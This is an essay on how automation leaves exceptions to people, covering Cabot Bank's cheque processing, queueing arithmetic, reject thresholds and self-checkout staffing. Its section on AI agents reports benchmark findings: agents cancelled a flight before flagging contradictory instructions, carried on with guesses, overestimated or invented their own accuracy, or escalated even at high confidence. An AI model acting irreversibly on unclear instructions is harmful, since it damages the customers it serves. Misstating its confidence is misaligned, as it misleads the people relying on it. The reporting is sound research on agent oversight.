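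The links between tasks can therefore explain much of the late start, but less of the decades that followed, when the cost of the equipment also mattered. Even a machine for a task with no such links would have reached the small towns last. And the operators' work was eventually automated even though it was closely connected to everything else at AT&T.

### How long does the last task last?

In the O-ring model, workers are protected only while people still do a bottleneck task, one that limits how much the whole process can produce. Imas argues that firms have the most to gain from automating that task. Suppose automating any one task costs $10 million. A firm that spends this on one of a worker's 20 remaining tasks must still pay the worker to do the other 19, but a firm that spends it on the last remaining task saves the whole wage.

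In the three-task example, a worker whose pay has risen can become too expensive to keep. Suppose m is 0.5 and the machines now cost only 0.01 each. With two machines and a worker, the firm has 0.23 left before it pays the worker. With three machines and no worker, output halves, but the firm keeps 0.095. It is therefore better off without the worker if the pay is above 0.135. Gans similarly warns that the effect on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is a credible alternative.

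By this argument, jobs with only a few important tasks are the most vulnerable. The essay's examples are long-haul truck drivers, who mostly drive while others load and unload, and warehouse workers who pick and pack. The essay describes management consultants as safer because AI would have to take over dealing with clients, coordinating teams and several other tasks.

Jobs dominated by one task, like the truck driver's, may be rare. Freund and Mann sorted about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 categories and had a language model estimate how much time each occupation spends on each category. A single category took up more than half of the time in only 2% of occupations. But the number of categories in a job is a poor guide to how much of it will remain if one machine can do several of them. A language model that can research, analyse data and make slides can automate three of the consultant's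 tasks.

Firms can also avoid the bottleneck by giving the remaining task to someone else. The insurer could employ a few full-time negotiators instead of ten handlers who each negotiate a little, if that saves more than it costs to hand over each case.

AI can lead firms either to combine tasks in one job or to split them between workers. A worker who only has to check AI's output needs less skill for that task, so combining it with others becomes cheaper. But AI can also write the summary a colleague needs to take over, which makes splitting the job cheaper. Demirer and colleagues therefore don't predict whether jobs will get broader or narrower.

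The skill needed for the remaining task also affects who gets to do it. Gans describes work by David Autor and Neil Thompson on whether automation removes the more expert or the less expert part of a job. When software does an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the clerk is left with solving problems and working with clients. Fewer people can do that work, so wages may rise while employment falls. If a machine takes over the most demanding part instead, more people qualify for what is left, and employment may rise while wages fall.

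Economists disagree about how far the O-ring model applies beyond a single worker. Fradkin and Benzell find it convincing for individuals, who can't easily replace their weaknesses with someone else's strengths, but much less convincing for a whole economy, where firms can reorganise jobs and customers can switch to a product with different weak links. For example, the shuttle's seals mattered more in the 1980s, when it was America's only way of putting people into orbit, than any one rocket's seals do when there are several kinds of rocket to choose from.

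Jones and Tonetti, on the other hand, argue that weak links hold back the entire economy. In their model, tasks are poor substitutes for one another even across the whole economy. Machines can do most tasks and improve rapidly, but the tasks that people still do limit output, so growth accelerates very slowly. The two views are easier to reconcile than they look, because finding a way around a weak link can take decades, as it did at AT&T.

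The most complete way around a bottleneck is to design a process without the human task. Imas's essay mentions "dark warehouses" abroad, which run around the clock with very few people. Their designers planned them for machines from the start, so they didn't need machines that could do each of a warehouse worker's tasks in a building made for people. Designing out the human task is much harder in a business where customers introduce the variation, such as a bank that has to accept cheques in any handwriting.

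## How much human work do the exceptions take?

The best figures on how much work exceptions take come from Cabot Bank, because it handled them on a separate floor and counted the staff on each floor. Autor and colleagues began studying the bank in April 1998, when it was one of the twenty largest in the United States and processed 2.8 million cheques a day. Over the next 15 months they held 25 interviews, watched people work for about ten hours in each department, and collected the bank's records of productivity and pay. About 3% of cheques were exceptions and went upstairs, while the rest stayed downstairs in deposit processing.

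### Two floors of one bank

Downstairs at the bank, a proof machine operator used to do nearly everything to a cheque. The operator removed the staples, typed in the amount, added up the deposit and, if the total was wrong, looked for the reason. In 1994 the bank introduced cheque cameras and reading software. Several workers could then open the same photograph of a cheque at once, without waiting for the paper to reach their desks. This made it easier to share the work, and the bank split the operator's job into separate tasks.

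| Work downstairs in 1998 | Who did it | Workers per million cheques | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing staples, turning cheques the right way | Check preparer | 16 | $9.51 |
| Reading clear amounts | Computer | None | None |
| Reading unclear amounts | Keyer | 15 | $10 plus a bonus for speed and accuracy |
| Finding errors in deposits | Image balancer | 22 | $11.00 |

In 1988 the same work had taken 67 proof machine operators per million cheques, at $10.03 an hour in 1998 dollars. By 1998 it took 53 people, 21% fewer. The bank laid nobody off, because takeovers had nearly tripled the number of cheques. Most of the operators moved into the new jobs. Those who became image balancers got 36 hours of classes, which started with computer games to get them used to a mouse.

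Upstairs, 650 clerks handled 65,000 exceptions a day. About 424 dealt with overdrafts, 98 with orders to stop a payment and 98 with signatures, and the other 30 moved boxes of cheques from one group to another. This arrangement coped badly with customers who were short of cash. Some delayed payment by writing several cheques and then stopping them, and a single large cheque could go to three clerks, each of whom had to find it in a box. The bank might then wrongly charge the customer both an overdraft fee and a stop-payment fee, and nobody in the department knew all the facts of the case.

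Managers asked the clerks what irritated them about their jobs. The clerks wanted the bank to divide the work by customer account, so that one person would deal with everything that went wrong on an account. The bank made this change before the cameras were ready, and to the managers' surprise it needed only 530 clerks for the same 65,000 exceptions. A year after imaging arrived, it needed 470.

Reorganisation therefore accounted for 120 of the 180 jobs cut, and imaging for 60. That split may understate the effect of imaging, since the managers designed the new jobs with it in mind. Imaging cut those 60 jobs because clerks no longer had to search for paper, but people still settled the exceptions.

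The jobs upstairs also got better. Average pay for ordinary clerks rose from $10.64 to $13.50 an hour after inflation, and they received 80 hours of training in the full range of exceptions. The bank classed 35% of staff as supervising others or working independently, up from 20%. Autor and colleagues report that managers found it hard to teach people to "see the whole picture", and that the new way of hiring favoured applicants who had been to college. People with only a high school education had held almost all of the 180 lost jobs, but the bank could cut the jobs without layoffs because 30% of the clerks left every year.

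The same cameras therefore made jobs narrower downstairs and broader upstairs. Autor and colleagues think the difference arose because the tasks upstairs were complementary. A clerk who has just processed a stop-payment order can guess that an overdraft notice on the same account is a mistake, but downstairs, removing staples doesn't help a clerk find an error in a deposit. The technology didn't require either choice, and some other banks kept their exceptions clerks specialised after they introduced imaging.

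### A hundred and fifty ordinary cheques

These figures are enough to compare the labour in an exception with that in an ordinary cheque, if the downstairs numbers are per million cheques a day. A footnote in the study supports that reading, since it gives 148 workers for 2.8 million cheques a night in 1998, or 53 per million.

| | Before the changes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cheques per worker per day | 14,900 | 18,900 |
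| Exceptions per worker per day | 100 | 138 |
| Ordinary cheques that take as much labour as one exception | 149 | 136 |

Assuming an eight-hour day, an ordinary cheque took about 2 seconds of work before the changes, and an exception took nearly 5 minutes. Afterwards, an ordinary cheque took about 1.5 seconds and an exception about 3.5 minutes.

Exceptions also took up most of the staff. The 470 clerks who handled them upstairs made up 76% of the 618 workers, and the other 148 worked downstairs. The true share was probably a little higher, because the load of 65,000 exceptions is only 2.3% of 2.8 million cheques and presumably dates from when the bank had fewer cheques. At 3% there would be 84,000 exceptions, which would need about 607 clerks, or 80% of the total. Both percentages leave out managers and the people who packed cheques to send back to customers and other banks.

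So if software had taken over every remaining job downstairs, the bank would have needed 53 fewer workers per million cheques. It would have needed about 72 fewer if it had cut the exception rate from 3% to 2%, assuming the exceptions that disappeared were typical.

A high exception rate can still require little human work. In 1999 the software downstairs could read only about 57% of the cheques, so keyers typed in the amounts on the other 43%. This took only 15 keyers per million cheques, compared with more than 200 clerks per million for the 3% upstairs, because a good keyer can read and type a number in about a second.

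### Why two percentage points can halve the work

More generally, the human work left in a partly automated task is:

Human time per case = exception rate × handling time + checking time

Handling time is how long a person spends on an exception. Checking time is how long people spend reviewing the cases the machine has settled, averaged over all cases.

Suppose each exception takes a person five minutes and nobody checks the other cases. At an exception rate of 4%, the average case needs 12 seconds of a person's time, and at 2% it needs 6 seconds. Raising the automated share from 96% to 98% therefore halves the human work, while raising it from 50% to 52% cuts it by only 4%.

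In practice the saving is often smaller. If someone also spends three seconds checking every case, halving the exceptions cuts human time per case from 15 seconds to 9, or by 40%. Machines also tend to take over the easiest exceptions first. Suppose half of the original exceptions took two minutes each and the other half took eight. A better machine that settles all the two-minute ones halves the exception rate, but leaving out checking time, human time per case falls only from 12 seconds to 9.6, or by 20%. The average handling time per exception rises from five minutes to eight, so a manager who looked only at that number might think the staff had become slower.

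### One attendant and eight machines

The formula gives the average workload, but staffing for the average isn't enough when customers are waiting for help. A hypothetical shop has eight self-checkout machines, 160 customers an hour and one attendant, who takes 90 seconds to handle each exception. At an exception rate of 10%, the 16 exceptions an hour take 24 minutes, or 40% of the attendant's time. At 25%, the 40 exceptions take the whole hour.

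The shop would be in trouble well before 25%, because exceptions don't arrive at regular intervals. Two customers may need help in the same minute and then nobody for five. The attendant can't save up the quiet minutes, so somebody waits. If exceptions arrive at random, and most are short but a few are long, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait:

Average wait = handling time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

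| Exception rate | Attendant busy | Average wait for help | Machines stuck, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 23 seconds | 0.25 |
| 10% | 40% | 1 minute | 0.7 |
| 15% | 60% | 2 minutes 15 seconds | 1.5 |
| 20% | 80% | 6 minutes | 4 |

Doubling the exception rate from 10% to 20% doubles the attendant's work but makes customers wait six times as long. It also puts half the machines out of use, because customers waiting for help are still standing at them. At 22.5% the formula gives nine stuck machines, but the shop has only eight. In practice, the queue would move to the front of the self-checkout area and the shop could no longer serve 160 customers an hour.

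Pooling attendants across areas shortens waits considerably without adding staff or reducing exceptions. Suppose the shop has two such areas, each with a 20% exception rate and its own attendant. If both attendants cover all sixteen machines, the average wait falls from 6 minutes to about 2 minutes 40 seconds, because an attendant who would otherwise be idle can help customers waiting in the other area.

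A small shop with one attendant has nobody to pool with. Unless the attendant has other work that they can drop at once, the shop must accept long waits or pay for idle time, which is 36 minutes in every hour at a 10% exception rate. Cabot Bank had less of a problem because a cheque, unlike a customer, can be left in a queue for an hour. Its clerks worked to a deadline, but they could use quiet periods to clear the backlog from busy ones.

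### When should a machine hand a case over?

The exception rate isn't a fixed property of a machine. Somebody has to choose how doubtful a case must be before it goes to a person. The standard answer is Chow's rule, named after the researcher who set it out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). With costs attached, it tells the machine to escalate whenever:

probability of an error × cost of an error > cost of a review

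If a review costs 50p and an error costs £10, the machine should hand over any case with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If an error costs only £2, the limit rises to 25%. The decision depends only on which side of the limit the probability falls, not on its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a review that costs a fifth as much as an error. The machine should then accept any answer that is more than 80% likely to be right, whether the figure is 88% or 96%.

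The rule helps explain why Cabot Bank checked the signature on every cheque for more than $2,000. At the old wage and the old average of nearly five minutes per exception, checking a signature cost about 85 cents. If the bank would have lost the full $2,000 on a forgery and the clerk could recognize one, checking was worthwhile as long as more than about one such cheque in 2,350 was forged. For a $20 cheque, more than one in 24 would have had to be forged.

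This simple version assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer in the 50p example gets 2% of cases wrong, a review is worth paying for only when the machine's chance of error is above 7%.

It also treats the burden of a review as fixed, but a review is more of a burden when it delays other cases. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include this delay when deciding whether to hand a case over. The best limit then changes with the length of the queue, so a case worth sending to an idle expert may not be worth sending to a busy one. They tested this with language models answering questions, including medical exam questions. Taking the queue into account made no difference when the experts could answer each case before the next arrived, but it made a large difference when they couldn't keep up.

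Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study several AI agents that share one person's attention. An agent that can continue other parts of its task may do best to ask early, because it can work while it waits for the answer. But answering one agent's question can delay the answer to another's, so no rule applied to each agent separately gives the best order for answering them. In 864 simulated cases, a method that compared tasks in pairs averaged 18% to 31% lower on the study's measure of cost than three common rules. The simulations assume that the person's answers are always right and that the chance of an agent finding the information by itself is known.

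Firms already make this kind of adjustment. Wang and colleagues mention OpenTable, a restaurant booking company whose AI customer-service agents follow escalation rules that the company can adjust when it is short-staffed. Whether a customer reaches a person can therefore depend on staffing that day as well as on the customer's problem.

### False alarms and errors that nobody notices

Any limit on which cases the machine handles itself leads to two kinds of mistake. In a false alarm, the machine hands over a case it had answered correctly, which wastes a person's time. In an unnoticed error, the machine accepts its own wrong answer. Moving the limit to reduce one kind of mistake increases the other.

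In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a small language model answered 1,218 test questions and got 89 (7.3%) wrong. If a reviewer took over the 20% of answers in which the model had least confidence, 25 errors would remain among the 975 accepted answers, an error rate of 2.6%. The reviewer would have to check 243 answers to catch 64 errors, and the other 179 would already be correct.

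Catching the last 25 errors would mean reviewing another 548 answers, because only the most confident 35% were free of errors. The reviewer would find an error in about one of every four answers in the first batch, but only about one of every 22 in the second. By Chow's rule, the second batch is worth reviewing only if an error costs more than about 22 times as much as a review. These figures come from one model on one test, without margins of error, but one would expect diminishing returns whenever confidence is a useful guide to accuracy.

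Cabot Bank faced the same choice with its cheque-reading software. A misread amount was expensive because somebody had to find it and correct its effects later, while a false alarm took a keyer about a second. Autor and colleagues report that the bank tuned the software to minimise the total cost. The 57% of cheques that the software read therefore depended partly on the bank's choice, and it could have read more if the bank had accepted more misreadings.

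The formula for human time should include a term for unnoticed errors, equal to how often they happen multiplied by how long they take to put right. Few firms can measure this, because a case that the machine accepts produces no evidence about whether it was right. Saketos and colleagues point out that this can mislead a system that learns from its reviewers. If its first few answers to one kind of question happen to be right, it stops handing over questions of that kind, so it no longer receives the corrections that would show it was wrong to stop. They propose starting from a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy and handing over more cases until there is enough evidence to raise the estimate.

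A firm can also have people check a random sample of accepted cases, but this takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If one accepted case in a thousand is wrong, people have to check about a thousand to find one error, and several thousand to tell whether the rate has changed.

Chow's rule also depends on the machine's estimates of its own accuracy. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejected cases when those estimates are off, and proposes a separate threshold for each category of case. Separate thresholds would suit a machine that overestimates its accuracy on handwritten sevens, for example, but is about right on everything else.

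### Do AI agents know when to ask?

A cheque reader produces a confidence score for every amount, and the bank decides how high the score must be for the reading to be accepted. A language model working as an agent often has no such adjustable threshold, so it has to detect partway through a task that something is missing or contradictory, and then stop.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested when eight language models, given no threshold, would act on their own predictions and when they would pass the decision to a person. The models predicted human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and each prompt included an estimate of how accurate such a prediction would be. Some models acted more often than not once the estimate reached about 53%, while others still escalated most cases above 90%. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its threshold.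 Without the accuracy estimate, the models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and situation.

Telling a model the costs helped if it also had more time to reason. When an error cost four times as much as a review, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65% of the time at first, and 87% when the prompt stated the costs and the model reasoned for longer. Another small model reached almost 100% after further training, but its prompt still included the accuracy estimate. When the researchers removed the estimate, the model made one up and scored about 84%. It had learned to apply Chow's rule to an estimate it was given, which is easier than estimating when it is likely to be wrong.

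Agents have done worse on longer tasks in which they have to discover the problem themselves. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or muddled several pieces of information in each. The agent could get every missing piece by asking for it, and could almost never finish without asking. With all the information supplied, four leading models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks, given three attempts. When they had to work out what to ask, they solved 5% to 39% of the database tasks and at most 9% of the programming tasks.

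The models failed in different ways. OpenAI's asked few questions and carried on with a guess, while Google's found more of the gaps in the database tasks but also asked many irrelevant questions. Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that nobody could fill by guessing, so agents would fail less often on everyday work than they did in these tests. The researchers also found that training improved a smaller model's questions, and that the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other.

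*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents for both kinds of mistake. Each of its 263 tasks has two nearly identical versions, one that the agent should carry out and one in which it should refuse or ask, for example because two records conflict. Across 17 models, agents handled 80.6% of the first versions correctly and 59.1% of the second. The best model got both versions right in only 59.5% of the pairs.

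Some agents noticed the problem too late. Given contradictory instructions for cancelling and rebooking a flight, seven models cancelled it before pointing out the contradiction. In tasks where the problem emerged only partway through, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had received the information that should have stopped it. When an agent escalates after cancelling the flight, the person who takes over has a harder case than the agent started with, because they now have to get the customer's seat back.

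Both tests used models that have since been replaced. In the more recent *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users asked for 74 tasks in their own words, leaving out details or adding conditions, and the agents could ask up to five questions. On the information-gathering tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 23% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, and the other seven models in no more than 5% each. Of the 609 questions in total, 53% were about something the user had already said, and 24% were about something the user had left out.

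Asking more questions wouldn't have solved most of the problem, however. In about 60% of the cases that lost marks, the agent worked on what the user asked for but got it wrong, and forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question didn't make up the loss. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate mobile phones, finds that agents word questions well once they decide to ask, but often fail to recognise that they need to.

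An agent can also escalate because a customer insists. In an example from *XYEval* (2026), a customer demands compensation for a flight that has already landed. The airline's agent checks the booking, finds that the rules forbid a refund and explains this. The customer gets angry and demands a supervisor, and the agent transfers the call. By Chow's rule this is a false alarm, since the answer was right and a person will have to repeat it. The airline might still prefer the transfer, if an angry customer who can't reach anyone costs more than five minutes of a supervisor's time.

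### Who should get the hard cases?

Firms were passing difficult cases to people who know more long before computers existed. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, explains why. It is often hard to tell in advance who can solve a problem, so production workers learn to handle the common and easy ones and pass the rest to specialists, who then don't have to spend time on easy problems.

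Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a version of this model in which a worker with knowledge z can solve a share z of the problems that come up. The worker passes the rest to a "solver", and each request takes up a fraction h of the time that the worker spends on one job, even if the solver doesn't know the answer. One solver can support n workers, where:

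h × n × (1 − z) = 1

This is the same calculation as the attendant's, with machines as the workers. In the invented shop, each machine serves a customer every three minutes and an exception takes 90 seconds, so h is 0.5. If the machines settle 75% of cases without help, one attendant can support eight machines, as before. That number rises to 20 at 90% and 200 at 99%. These are upper limits because the model leaves out queues.

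Garicano and Hubbard (2016), in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimate that dividing work by difficulty raises the output of American law firms by at least 30%, compared with lawyers who share an office but don't divide work this way. It also widens the earnings gap between top lawyers and those in the middle.

Ide and Talamàs then add AI, which can take either place in the hierarchy. The results depend on the AI's level of knowledge and on whether it can work by itself or only advise.

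| Kind of AI | What happens to the exceptions | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Works by itself, knows as much as a worker | More people move from routine work to exceptions | The most knowledgeable gain, the least knowledgeable lose |
| Works by itself, knows as much as a solver | AI takes over many of them, and some solvers go back to routine work | Both the most and the least knowledgeable |
| Can only advise | AI helps people with them, and people do all the routine work | Mainly the least knowledgeable |

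Cabot Bank resembles the top row. The software took over routine work, the people who handled exceptions became more skilled and better paid, and applicants without a college education were less likely to get a job there. But in the model, people displaced by AI always find other work, because Ide and Talamàs assume that there are more jobs than people and machines can do. In the model, a rule that limits AI to advice would protect the least knowledgeable people but reduce total output compared with letting AI work by itself.

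The model suggests that exceptions should stay with people only as long as they know more than the machine. It leaves out exceptions that need authority, such as the false signatures that Cabot Bank's clerks could spot but not act on. Similarly, a shop may want an employee to refuse a sale of alcohol even if a machine is better at judging ages.

### Out of practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can make people lose what they know, whereas in these models they keep it. She wrote about chemical plants and aircraft, where a computer runs the process and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. The designer automates whatever they can and leaves the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator then loses the skill those tasks need, because physical skills fade without use and people are slow to remember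 things they rarely have to think about.

The timing makes this worse. An operator usually has to take over because the process is behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than running it normally. The operator also starts without knowing what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to take over a failing process quickly can't do that, and neither can an employee who picks up a customer's case halfway through.

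Watching the machine doesn't keep people in practice either. Bainbridge cites experiments on attention which found that even highly motivated people can't watch something for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. This is a problem for any firm that relies on people to check the cases a machine has accepted. If only one in a thousand is wrong, the checker will find no mistakes on most days and may well miss one when it occurs.

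How far this applies to service work depends on how often exceptions come up. Bainbridge accepted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. A clerk at Cabot Bank handled about 138 exceptions a day, so that clerk was not at risk of forgetting how to handle them. The risk is greater for someone who supervises 200 machines that each rarely fail, and for anyone whose exceptions are all different.

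The loss also takes time to show, as with the insurer's claims handlers. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 were relying on people who had learned to run them by hand. The same could have happened downstairs at Cabot Bank, where managers recruited image balancers from among the proof machine operators because they had already shown they could find the errors in a deposit. People hired after the old job had gone would have had to learn to find those errors some other way.

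Bainbridge's suggested remedy was to let operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or to give them a simulator if that was too risky. In a shop or a call centre, this would mean giving staff some ordinary cases that the machine could settle. Half an hour in an eight-hour shift would use about 6% of their time. This practice would be hard to justify to a manager who bought the machine to save labour, especially once exceptions became rare, which is when Bainbridge thought operators might need the most training.

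## Why does self-checkout still need staff?

Shops bought self-checkout machines largely to save on employees. They still keep an employee nearby, because customers can't always finish a sale without help.

Kroger installed the first self-checkout machines in its Atlanta shops in 1986, according to *Please Wait, Help is on the Way* (Eom and Schneider, 2024). Most large supermarket chains now have them. *Global Study on Self-checkout in Retail* (Beck, 2022) surveyed 93 retailers and found that 96% of the grocers among them used the usual kind of machine, where the customer scans each item, puts it in a bagging area and pays.

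### One basket and seven reasons to call someone

Suppose a customer brings a loaf of bread, a bottle of wine, a steak with a security tag, a bag of frozen peas and some loose apples to a self-checkout. The loaf scans immediately, but each of the other items may require an employee's help.

A self-checkout machine won't sell wine until an employee has confirmed that the customer is old enough. If a steak has a security tag, an employee has to remove it or it will set off the alarm at the door. Frost on a bag of peas can stop the scanner from reading the barcode. If apples have no barcode, the customer has to find the right kind in a menu that lists several.

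The bagging area is also a scale. It compares the weight of the bagged items with the weight of the scanned items, and stops the sale if they differ. The customer may have bagged something without scanning it, or may just have leaned on the scale or moved a bag. ECR Retail Loss' *Self Checkout*, a guide from an industry group that studies how shops lose stock, says these checks cause many false alarms, particularly when the shop's list of product weights is out of date.

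When the customer taps a bank card, the bank may require a PIN, and a customer who doesn't notice can leave without having paid. Some shops also have cameras above the machines, with software that compares the items crossing the scanner with those on the bill. If an item seems to be missing from the bill, the software may prompt the customer to scan it again or alert an employee.

| Reason for the call | What the employee does | Main cause |
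|---|---|---|
| Alcohol or another restricted item | Judges the customer's age and checks identification | Legal duty |
| Security tag | Removes it | Customer conduct (the risk of theft) |
| Unreadable barcode | Enters the item by hand | Machine limit |
| Loose produce | Finds it in the menu | Machine limit |
| Weight mismatch | Looks at the bag and clears the alert | Machine limit or customer conduct |
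| Failed payment | Helps the customer pay again | Machine limit |
| Suspected missed scan | Checks the items against the bill | Customer conduct |

A better scanner would help with the peas, but the shop would still have a legal duty to check the age of a customer buying wine. The shop chooses to use the tag, just as Cabot Bank chose to have a clerk check the signature on large cheques. Weight mismatches are the hardest to classify because the scale can't distinguish a stolen item from a customer's handbag.

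### How often does somebody have to come?

At a 2021 meeting of ECR Retail Loss, one retailer said that only 3% of its self-checkout transactions needed an employee, while others put the figure at 30% or more. Some of the difference comes from what they sell, because a shop that sells spirits has to check more customers' ages. At one retailer, age checks and weight mismatches accounted for 80% of the calls for staff. The hypothetical shop with eight machines and one attendant could no longer keep up when the exception rate rose a little above 20%, so a similar shop with a rate of 30% or more would need a second attendant or fewer customers.

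*Redefining Self-Service Success in North America Grocery Retail*, a study by Incisiv and the checkout-machine maker Diebold Nixdorf, describes a large European grocer where calls for staff help added 30 seconds to one in five transactions. Handling those calls took about 2,000 staff hours a week across the chain, equivalent to 50 full-time employees. Diebold Nixdorf reports that this grocer had the longest delays among similar retailers. The company sells advice on reducing that staff time, so it had a reason to choose a bad case.

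In *Working on the ‘Front Line’ of Retail Self-checkout* (ECR Retail Loss, 2022), Adrian Beck surveyed 6,170 employees who supervise self-checkout machines at nine large retailers in Europe, the United States and Australia. Most (59%) usually worked alone. A quarter said they couldn't monitor all their machines, and another 38% said they could only when the shop was quiet.

Beck also asked staff how often different problems came up, and 62% said age checks came up many times an hour. The figure was 59% for security tags, 56% for weight alerts, and almost a quarter each for unreadable barcodes, loose produce and contactless payments. Still, more than half of the staff dealt with each of those last three problems at least once an hour.

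These are impressions rather than counts, and one retailer supplied half of the responses. Employees also have an obvious reason to say that they need more colleagues, as 96% did in one form or another. But their answers vary plausibly with workload. 47% of staff with one to four machines said they could cope, compared with 26% of those with nine or more. Training seems to matter too. Of those who had trained for only an hour or so, 35% said they could cope, compared with 53% of those who had trained for at least a day.

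### From cashier to supervisor

Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2024) interviewed 22 current and former American cashiers for *Pseudo-Automation* about how self-checkout had changed their work. At an ordinary till, a cashier deals with one customer at a time, and most of the conversation is routine. At self-checkout, a cashier may have six customers at once and usually speaks to one only because something has gone wrong.

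The pace of the work is also uneven. A cashier in rural Pennsylvania found it boring most of the time, because few customers used the machines, and stressful when several machines raised alerts at once. Another cashier described thieves who worked in pairs. One would set off an alert on purpose, and while the cashier dealt with it, the other would leave a different machine without paying.

Telling customers they have missed an item can sound like an accusation, so some cashiers blamed the machine, even when they suspected theft. Others offered so much help that the customer knew somebody was watching, which Moradi and colleagues call "hyperservicing". Both approaches require tact, which is also what makes calming an angry customer a non-routine task. In Beck's survey, 32% of the supervisors said violence or verbal abuse happened at least weekly.

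Staffed tills changed too, because customers with a few simple items moved to the machines and those with full trolleys stayed. *Self-checkout registers lead to significantly higher shrinkage* (Neerman, 2026) reports that in shops with self-checkout, the machines handle 54% of transactions but only 41% of sales. The average self-checkout purchase is therefore worth about 60% of the average purchase at a staffed till. A shop that compared cashiers' speed before and after installing the machines might wrongly conclude that its cashiers had become slower.

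Eom and Schneider also found signs that shops cut staff too far. Among more than 14,000 workers surveyed at large American service firms, 61% of those whose workplace had self-checkout said it was always or often short of staff, compared with 52% of the others. The comparison adjusts for workers' age, pay and several other factors, but it can't show that the machines caused the shortages, because chains that already struggle to hire may be more likely to buy them.

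### Who does the scanning?

Self-checkout automates less than it appears to. At a staffed till, the scanner already reads the barcode and the computer adds up the bill. The cashier finds the barcode, moves the item past the scanner and often bags it. At self-checkout, the customer does all of this instead. Moradi and colleagues call this "pseudo-automation" because the shop has passed the task to an unpaid person rather than a machine.

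Shops shifted work from staff to customers long before self-checkout. Until the early twentieth century, a grocer's customer usually handed a list to a clerk, who fetched and measured everything on it. The first Piggly Wiggly shop, which opened in the United States in 1916, had customers collect the goods themselves.

In the task models, each task goes to whoever does it most cheaply, and a customer's work costs the shop nothing. Suppose a cashier scans and bags a basket in 2 minutes, while a customer takes 3 minutes and needs an average of 15 seconds of an attendant's time. The total work rises from 120 seconds to 195, but the paid work, which is the only part that official productivity figures count, falls by almost 90%, from 120 seconds to 15.

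This is why economists often use self-checkout as an example of "so-so" automation, which displaces workers without raising productivity much. Acemoglu told MIT News that a self-checkout kiosk is "a labor-shifting device, rather than a productivity-increasing device".

The label describes the shop's costs better than the customer's experience. A customer at a staffed till has to stand there anyway, and may prefer three minutes of scanning to five minutes in a queue. Santiago Gallino, who studies retail operations, told Knowledge at Wharton that shops are "transferring the labor to the customer", but he also said that he uses the machines himself when the lines are long. Some customers use them only because the shop has closed most of its staffed tills.

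Having customers scan their own shopping also creates exceptions. Cashiers scan all day and learn routines, such as checking the bottom of the trolley and inside large items. Customers have no training and lose nothing if they make a mistake in their own favour.

Some shops have automated the scanning. Uniqlo, a clothing chain, attaches a radio tag to every garment, and its checkouts detect the tags without anyone looking for a barcode. This is difficult for a supermarket, which would have to tag every tin and apple.

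### The shop with no checkout

Amazon tried to automate grocery scanning with Just Walk Out, a system it unveiled in 2016. Customers scanned a code from an app to enter the shop, took what they wanted and left. Cameras, sensors and weight pads in the shelves tracked what each person picked up or put back, and the receipt arrived within about 20 minutes. Customers didn't have to find barcodes or tap cards, so several of the usual exceptions could not happen.

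According to Moradi and colleagues, the news site *The Information* reported in 2024 that a team of roughly 1,000 people in India had reviewed about 70% of transactions at Amazon's shops in 2022. Amazon denied that its shops relied on "human reviewers watching from afar" and said the team was labelling data, which is a normal part of developing an AI system.

The two accounts differ most on what the reviews were for. If somebody had to check the video before a purchase could go through, the exception rate was 70% and the shop had moved its cashiers' work to India. If people labelled the video afterwards to reduce the system's future mistakes, most of that work was part of the cost of building the system and would shrink as it improved. An employee watching a video could also be approving the purchase and labelling the video at once. A receipt that takes 20 minutes leaves time for a person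 to check the purchase, but a computer may also need a while to resolve a difficult case, so the delay doesn't show which account is right.

Either way, the shops still employed people to stock shelves and help customers. Amazon removed the system from its larger Fresh supermarkets in 2024, and in January 2026 it announced it would close its remaining Fresh and Go shops. It kept selling the technology to other businesses, such as stadium shops, where customers are in a hurry and buy a few items from a small range.

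### The errors that nobody is called about

A self-checkout machine can call an employee only when it detects a problem. If it misses one, the goods leave the shop unpaid for and add to its losses, which retailers call shrink. The shop may not find out until it next counts its stock, and even then it won't know how the goods went missing.

The most comprehensive study of these losses, according to the University of Leicester, is its criminologist Matt Hopkins's *Self-Checkout Loss Report 2026*. ECR Retail Loss commissioned it, and 39 retailers took part. Their losses rose by an average of 22% in the first year after they introduced self-checkout. The causes differ greatly in how common and how expensive they are:

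| Error | Share of self-checkout transactions | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Missed scan | 1% to 4.8% | €2.50 |
| Wrong item chosen from the menu | 0.18% to 0.2% | €1.50 |
| Walkaway (the customer pays for nothing) | Much rarer | €88 |

In 1,000 transactions, missed scans would therefore cost between €25 and €120, and wrong menu choices about €3. One walkaway costs as much as 35 missed scans. *Tackling the Self-Checkout “Walkaway” Problem*, ECR Retail Loss's 2025 survey of 18 retailers, found that some estimated walkaways at 20% to 30% of their self-checkout losses. Nearly all the retailers thought the problem was getting worse as more customers paid by contactless card.

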